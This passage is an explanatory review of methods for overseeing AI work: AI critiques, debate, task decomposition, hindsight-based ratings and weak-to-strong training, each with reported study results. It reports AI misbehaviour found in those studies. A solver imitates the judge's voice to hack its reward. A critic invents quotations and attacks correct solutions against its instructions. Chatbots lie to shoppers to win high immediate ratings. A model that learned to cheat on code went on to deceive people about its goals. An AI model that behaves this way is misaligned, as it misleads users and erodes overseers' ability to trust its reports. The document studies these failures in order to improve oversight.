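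CriticGPT caught far more of the planted bugs than human reviewers, who had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about fifty minutes on each program. The researchers also ran it on ChatGPT training answers, mostly not code, that a first rater had called flawless. When it reported a problem, a contractor who read the critique agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, a second contractor rated "flawless" answers that poorly only 6% of the time. Part of the difference arises because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged. The 24% figure also means that about three in four of its reports were wrong or not serious.

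Critics that reported more problems found more real bugs but also reported more that did not exist. Suppose 20 of 100 answers contain a serious error, and a rater working alone notices 8 of them. A critic catches 16 but also reports nonexistent errors in 20 of the 80 correct answers. If the rater accepts every report, she approves 4 wrong answers instead of 12, but she also rejects 20 correct ones. That may be worthwhile if the false reports are spread randomly across the correct answers, but if they fall mostly on answers that use unusual methods, training will teach the model to avoid those methods.

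McAleese and colleagues warn that critics can introduce new biases of this kind. People who edited the critic's output removed some of its false reports but still submitted more false reports than people working alone. The researchers showed that critiques help people find errors, but they did not train a model on the assisted ratings, so they did not show that critiques lead to a better policy.

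How the help is presented also matters. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had crowdworkers check facts in sentences written by Gemini, Google's model. An AI fact-checker was right on 87.7% of the 1,918 sentences, and individual raters on 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, it was right only about 60% of the time, and people did better. The researchers showed raters different parts of the AI's output on these sentences.

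Unaided raters were right 69.3% of the time. Search results and quotations from the web raised this to 73.3%, but raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict were not significantly more accurate than unaided raters. These raters did very well when the AI was right and worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. Quotations alone improved accuracy when the AI was right and did not reduce it when the AI was wrong.

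The best system used the AI's verdict when the AI was confident and otherwise took a majority vote of raters who were shown quotations. It was right on 91.3% of all the sentences. By a later round, the raters had become better at the task and the quotations no longer helped them. Showing them the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, now made them less accurate. If raters mostly copy the AI's verdict, their ratings add little to what an AI judge would provide without them.

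Critiques can also help AI judges under some conditions. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had weaker models judge programs and puzzle solutions by stronger ones. Adding a critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings, mainly because judges approved fewer wrong answers. The false positive rate fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the rate of rejecting correct answers hardly changed.

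In the other two pairings, the critic was about as good as the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tended to repeat the critic's claims without checking them. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but it is plausible that a critic can help only if it notices something the judge missed and the judge then checks it.

A critic that reads the same clean log as the rater can't report an error that the agent suppressed. It also won't report a mistake that it would make itself, which is a serious limit when the critic and the agent are copies of the same model.

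### Debate on a reading question

A critic can mislead a rater as easily as the original answer could. Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 partly to address this problem. Two equally capable models defend opposite answers, and a judge decides which is right. Training is zero-sum, so each model is rewarded for exposing the other's false claims, and the hope is that a lie will be harder to defend than to refute.

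In the study by Wen and colleagues, selective quotations persuaded an evaluator that the Belphins, the rulers in a science-fiction story, were an alien race and not robots. An imagined debate on this question, with a judge who hasn't read the story, could go like this:

1. Both debaters read the story. One has to argue for robots and the other for an alien race, and they write their opening arguments at the same time.
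2. The debater for the alien race quotes a sentence in which a character calls the Belphins visitors from the stars. A program confirms that the sentence is in the text.
3. The debater for robots replies that this was only the character's belief, and quotes a later passage in which the character finds out what they really are.
4. The debater for the alien race can dispute what the later passage means, but can't remove it from the debate.
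5. The judge decides whether the later passage overrules the earlier one.

The judge has to compare two short passages instead of reading about 5,000 tokens. She could still get it wrong, for instance if the later passage is ambiguous or if the honest debater fails to find it.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports that in early tests on QuALITY questions in 2022, short debates did not improve judges' accuracy. Later studies hid the story from the judge and got better results. Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debates between strong language models helped weaker judges in this setting, and that judges became more accurate when the debaters were optimised to be persuasive. The second result is the opposite of what Wen and colleagues found for a single model arguing alone.

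However, Elasky and colleagues point out that the advantage shrinks when the judge can read the story too. So some of the benefit probably came from quoting relevant passages, which a good search tool could also do. Quoting would still help a rater who has no time to read the lease, but it would be much less useful to one who has read all of it and can't follow the legal argument.

### Newer tests with people and in training

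Carro and colleagues tested debate on people who often started with the wrong idea. The questions covered ten scientific and technological developments that few people know much about, such as the history of supersonic airliners. Participants chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Another group questioned a single AI adviser that the researchers had told to defend one of the statements.

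Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% with the single adviser. The gain from debate is less impressive than it looks, because those participants started below 50% and random guessing alone would have raised their score by almost nine points. The percentages imply a group of 92 people, which is too few for 57.6% to be clearly better than guessing.

Other results from the study are more convincing. When the researchers added participants who read the same kind of debate before a group discussion, accuracy after the debate was 61.3%. Combining answers in small groups, with more weight for confident ones, raised it to 65.3%. Discussing the debate in a group added nothing. The comparison with a single adviser also somewhat overstates the benefit of debate, because the adviser had to defend a false statement half the time, whether or not it would have chosen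 to.

Debate did not consistently help AI judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

These studies used debaters that had not been trained to win. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model to play both sides of a debate on hard mathematics problems. The solver wrote a solution, and the critic argued that it was wrong. A weaker, fixed model judged each exchange eight times. If six verdicts favoured the solver, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic received 0.25. In these runs, the researchers used an answer key only to measure the results. For comparison, they trained another copy of the model using rewards based on the answer key.

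Without a critic, the solver learned to exploit the judge by adding comments to its solutions that imitated the judge's voice. About 90% of solutions contained these comments before a third of the training was over. The solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed about as reliable as before, and the solver's accuracy stayed near its peak.

| Source of the solver's reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
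|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge who also reads a critique | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the answer key. The difference in peak accuracy is only two points, and Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important. Stability matters because a developer without an answer key can't see when accuracy has peaked and may keep training past that point.

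In early runs, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every exchange, because length swayed the judge. The researchers stopped this by limiting critiques to 150 words, which also left less room to explain a subtle error. They think a critic will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict it.

In debate experiments with a weakened judge, the critic invented quotations from the solution and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem. Letting the solver reply compensated for much of the judge's weakness. In some runs, the critic was instructed to confirm correct solutions, but it learned to attack them anyway because its reward rose whenever the solver lost. Invented flaws are therefore a bigger danger in debate than with an ordinary critic, and debate relies on the other side to expose them.

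All of this happened on mathematics problems, where the solver can refute a false claim about a calculation by doing the calculation. On a question of taste or strategy, the solver may have no equally decisive reply. There is also little sign that developers use such methods outside research. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) states that there is no known documented case of a frontier laboratory using them in production.

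### Splitting a task into smaller questions

Debate narrows a question to the point in dispute. Decomposition also narrows what people must judge, but in advance, by splitting a task into questions they can answer reliably and then combining the answers. With the lease, a rater can read one clause at a time and check whether it sets a penalty for leaving early. If any clause does, the confident answer that quoted clause 9 was wrong.

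Bowkis and colleagues doubt that AI safety research can be split into parts that are easy to judge. One of their subquestions is how relevant an experiment on a deliberately flawed model is to whether the next model is scheming. That is a smaller question than whether the next model is safe, but experts would still disagree about it, and a wrong answer could invalidate the whole assessment. Splitting the task still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but nobody knows how often that is true of AI safety research.

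Combining the answers is a separate problem. Debate and similar methods usually treat a conclusion as a logical argument, which holds if every step holds, but in research each step has only some probability of being true. Suppose a conclusion needs ten claims to be true, and people have correctly judged each to be 95% likely. If the claims are independent, the conclusion is about 60% likely. It could be as much as 95% likely if the claims tend to be false together, or as little as 50% if they tend to be false in different circumstances. Checking any single claim more carefully would not narrow this range.

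Checking the claims in pairs may not be enough either. If three studies each have a 50% chance of being wrong and their errors are independent, all three are wrong 12.5% of the time. If the third is instead wrong exactly when the first two are both right or both wrong, any two studies are still independent of each other, but all three are wrong 25% of the time. Real errors are unlikely to follow such a neat pattern, but Bowkis and colleagues expect large bodies of AI-written research to contain dependencies that are just as hard to notice.

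One proposal is to have an AI agent condense many papers into a few new ones, so that people have less to read and fewer correlations to consider. The agent's score would depend on how well another agent could predict the original papers' conclusions from the new ones. Errors in the original papers would presumably survive, because the score would reward agreement with their conclusions, right or wrong.

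### Feedback once the outcome is known

People can correct some misjudgements themselves once they see the result. If an agent makes a mistake when changing a booking, the customer may thank it at first, but she will see the mistake when she gets her ticket. *Learning through Discernment* (2026) describes a test in which small models learned from conversations where a simulated customer seemed satisfied, although the customer couldn't see whether the agent had done the job properly. In one run, the agent had failed the task in 20 of the 34 conversations that counted as good. The customers thanked it sincerely, but it had charged the wrong card or missed a detail.

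Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, proposed collecting ratings after the user knows the outcome. Waiting for real outcomes would be slow, and letting people suffer bad ones would be unethical, so they simulate the outcome and show it to the rater first. In simplified notation, the two kinds of rating are

$$V_{\text{before}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b}\big[U(s)\big], \qquad V_{\text{after}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P}\big[U(s)\big]$$

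where $s$ is the state of the world, $U(s)$ is how well things turn out for the user, $b$ is what she believes after the conversation, and $P$ is the simulator's estimate. A model can raise $V_{\text{before}}$ by changing what she believes. It can't raise $V_{\text{after}}$ in that way, as long as the simulator never reads the conversation.

The main test was an online shop where the chatbot, but not the user, could see the features of three products. A user scored 0 for buying nothing, −1 for buying a product that didn't meet her requirement, and up to 1 for buying one that did, depending on its price compared with that of the cheapest suitable product.

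Suppose a user needs a television with 8K resolution, and none of the three available has it. She scores 1 if she buys a television with 8K, −1 if she buys one without it, and 0 if she buys nothing. If the chatbot admits that none has 8K, she buys nothing and scores 0. If it claims that the cheapest one does and she is 90% sure it is telling the truth, her expected score is $0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times (-1) = 0.8$. She would therefore rate the lie higher than the honest answer if she rated the chatbot immediately. If she waited until the television arrived, she would know that her score was −1 and would rate the honest answer higher.

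The results largely matched this example. When Llama-2-7B was trained on immediate ratings from a larger model playing the user, average satisfaction reached 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but the users' true score fell to −0.71. Training with simulated hindsight instead lowered satisfaction to 0.41 and raised the true score to 0.18.

Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with the help of two versions of a similar model, Llama-3-8B:

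| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating right after the conversation (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning whether the product was suitable | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company that looked only at the first row would have seen no reason to prefer the honest model. The study shows this with real people's ratings, though both models were trained on ratings from simulated users. The chatbots' replies were also prepared in advance, so participants couldn't ask their own questions.

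If the simulator read the conversation, a chatbot's false claim that the television had 8K might mislead the simulator too, and the claim would again earn a reward. Liang and colleagues therefore don't show the simulator the conversation. They argue that the model then has no incentive to influence the simulator's mistakes, because nothing it writes affects them. In one test they used the chatbot's own model as the simulator. It predicted outcomes less accurately, but the true score still reached 0.12.

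The separation doesn't remove every opportunity for reward hacking. If the simulator is too optimistic about cheap hotels, a travel assistant gets more reward for recommending them, even if it describes them truthfully. In the shop, a table of features settled whether a product met the requirement, but no such table exists for what happens when someone leaves her job or writes to her sister. A simulator's guesses about those outcomes may have many biases that a policy can exploit.

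The simulation also has to look far enough ahead. Liang and colleagues prove that stopping after $N$ steps can misstate the difference between two policies by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}\,(r_{\max} - r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}$$

where $\gamma$ is how much each step counts relative to the one before, and $r_{\max} - r_{\min}$ is the largest possible difference in reward at one step. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a largest difference of 1, the error could be as much as 3.1 after ten steps but only 0.05 after fifty. Ten steps may be plenty for a television and far too few for advice about a career.

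Hindsight also needs an outcome that reveals the mistake. If a chatbot wrongly tells a user that she was right in a quarrel with her sister, she may take her sister's silence as further proof. Safety assessments are even harder to judge in hindsight, because the outcome that reveals a mistake could be the accident the assessment was supposed to prevent.

### Training on tasks that can be checked

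Developers can also leave the difficult task out of training and reward the model on tasks with reliable answers instead. They hope that it learns something that carries over to the difficult task, such as reasoning carefully or reporting its failures honestly. Training then doesn't reward the model for misleading raters on the difficult task, because no one rates its work there.

Weak-to-strong experiments test a version of this idea. Burns and colleagues (2023) trained a strong model on labels from a weaker one, which stood in for a person supervising a more capable AI. The usual measure is the share of the performance gap that the strong model recovers:

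$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{\text{strong model trained on weak labels} - \text{weak model}}{\text{strong model trained on correct labels} - \text{weak model}}$$

If the weak model scores 60%, and the strong model scores 75% when trained on the weak model's labels and 80% when trained on correct labels, the strong model has recovered three quarters of the 20-point gap.

A strong model trained on a weaker teacher's labels can beat the teacher because it fails to reproduce some of the teacher's mistakes. *Trust Functions* (2026) cites theoretical work that relates this gain to how badly the strong model fits the labels. Random mistakes are hard to fit, so the strong model tends to ignore them. But if the teacher marks every confident answer as correct, the strong model can easily learn that pattern. Hard-to-supervise tasks are defined by such systematic mistakes, so results from teachers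 whose mistakes are more random may overstate how well the method would work on these tasks.

The method also becomes less reliable when the new task differs from the training task, as it does when moving from easy tasks to hard ones. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, found that when the data differed from the training data, the strong model often did worse than its weak supervisors. They then trained with several weak models and learned how much to trust each, which beat other methods by more than 30% on the unfamiliar data.

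Some easy-to-hard results are more encouraging. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) trained a classifier to predict whether a strong model knows the answer to a question, which helps decide when to rely on weak labels. The classifier was trained only on questions from one science test, but it generalized somewhat to other subjects, including mathematics, and to other levels of difficulty.

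Honesty learned on one task may also carry over to others. Liang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B only on shopping conversations and tested it on public benchmarks. Its accuracy on questions designed to catch made-up answers was 41% before this training, 52% after training with hindsight, and 38% after training on immediate ratings. A measure of how far its answers shifted with the user's preferences fell only slightly after training with hindsight, from 68.5% to 66.7%.

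Correct rewards don't guarantee that a model learns a general skill. When Kenton and colleagues rewarded their solver with the answer key, its reward was much higher on the training problems than on new problems of the same kind. The gap was smaller when an AI judge gave the reward, and the researchers don't yet know why. Harmful behavior can also carry over to new situations. In Anthropic's experiment, a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks went on to deceive people about its goals.

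Even when a method works, it is hard to confirm that it does. Bowkis and colleagues consider an agent that has to design experiments to reveal whether a model is honest. Developers could train the agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests, since those predictions are easy to check. The two tasks look closely related, but if the existing tests don't measure honesty, the agent has learned to predict the wrong thing. To find out whether this has happened, someone would have to judge the agent's new experiments, and developers would choose this training method because people judge such experiments badly.

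A developer could therefore be unable to tell from test scores and approval ratings which of two models to use. Suppose both score 90% on tasks with answer keys, but one has learned to find the right answer and the other to write whatever a checker would accept. On the target task, the first is right 80% of the time and the second 50%, but the second is more persuasive when it is wrong, so raters approve of 75% of the answers from each.

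This problem is less severe when checking is expensive but possible, since a developer can still check a random sample. Bowkis and colleagues recommend experiments with experts and non-experts, which could also show what kinds of training carry over. For tasks that nobody can judge, they see two possibilities: a theory of generalisation good enough to predict the result, or better oversight of the target task, which again means using methods like critiques and debate.

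### Matching the approaches to the difficulties

| Approach | Unclear goal | Expensive checking | Biased judgement | Hidden actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI critiques | Little help | Helps if the rater can quickly confirm a reported flaw | Helps with flaws the rater overlooked, but can add the critic's own biases | Helps only if the critic can see what the agent did |
| Debate and decomposition | Little help, since subquestions still need judgement | Helps if the dispute comes down to something the judge can check | Some gains for human judges, mixed results for AI judges | Helps only if the opponent can see what the agent did |
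| Feedback with hindsight | Some help, since people may discover what they wanted | Helps if the outcome comes soon or is easy to simulate | Helps if the outcome reveals the mistake | Helps if the action affects an outcome that the user notices |
| Training on checkable tasks | No help in defining the goal | Avoids the cost in training, and a sample can confirm the result | Avoids the bias in training, but nobody can confirm the result without better judgement | Helps if the checker sees the real result and honest reporting carries over |
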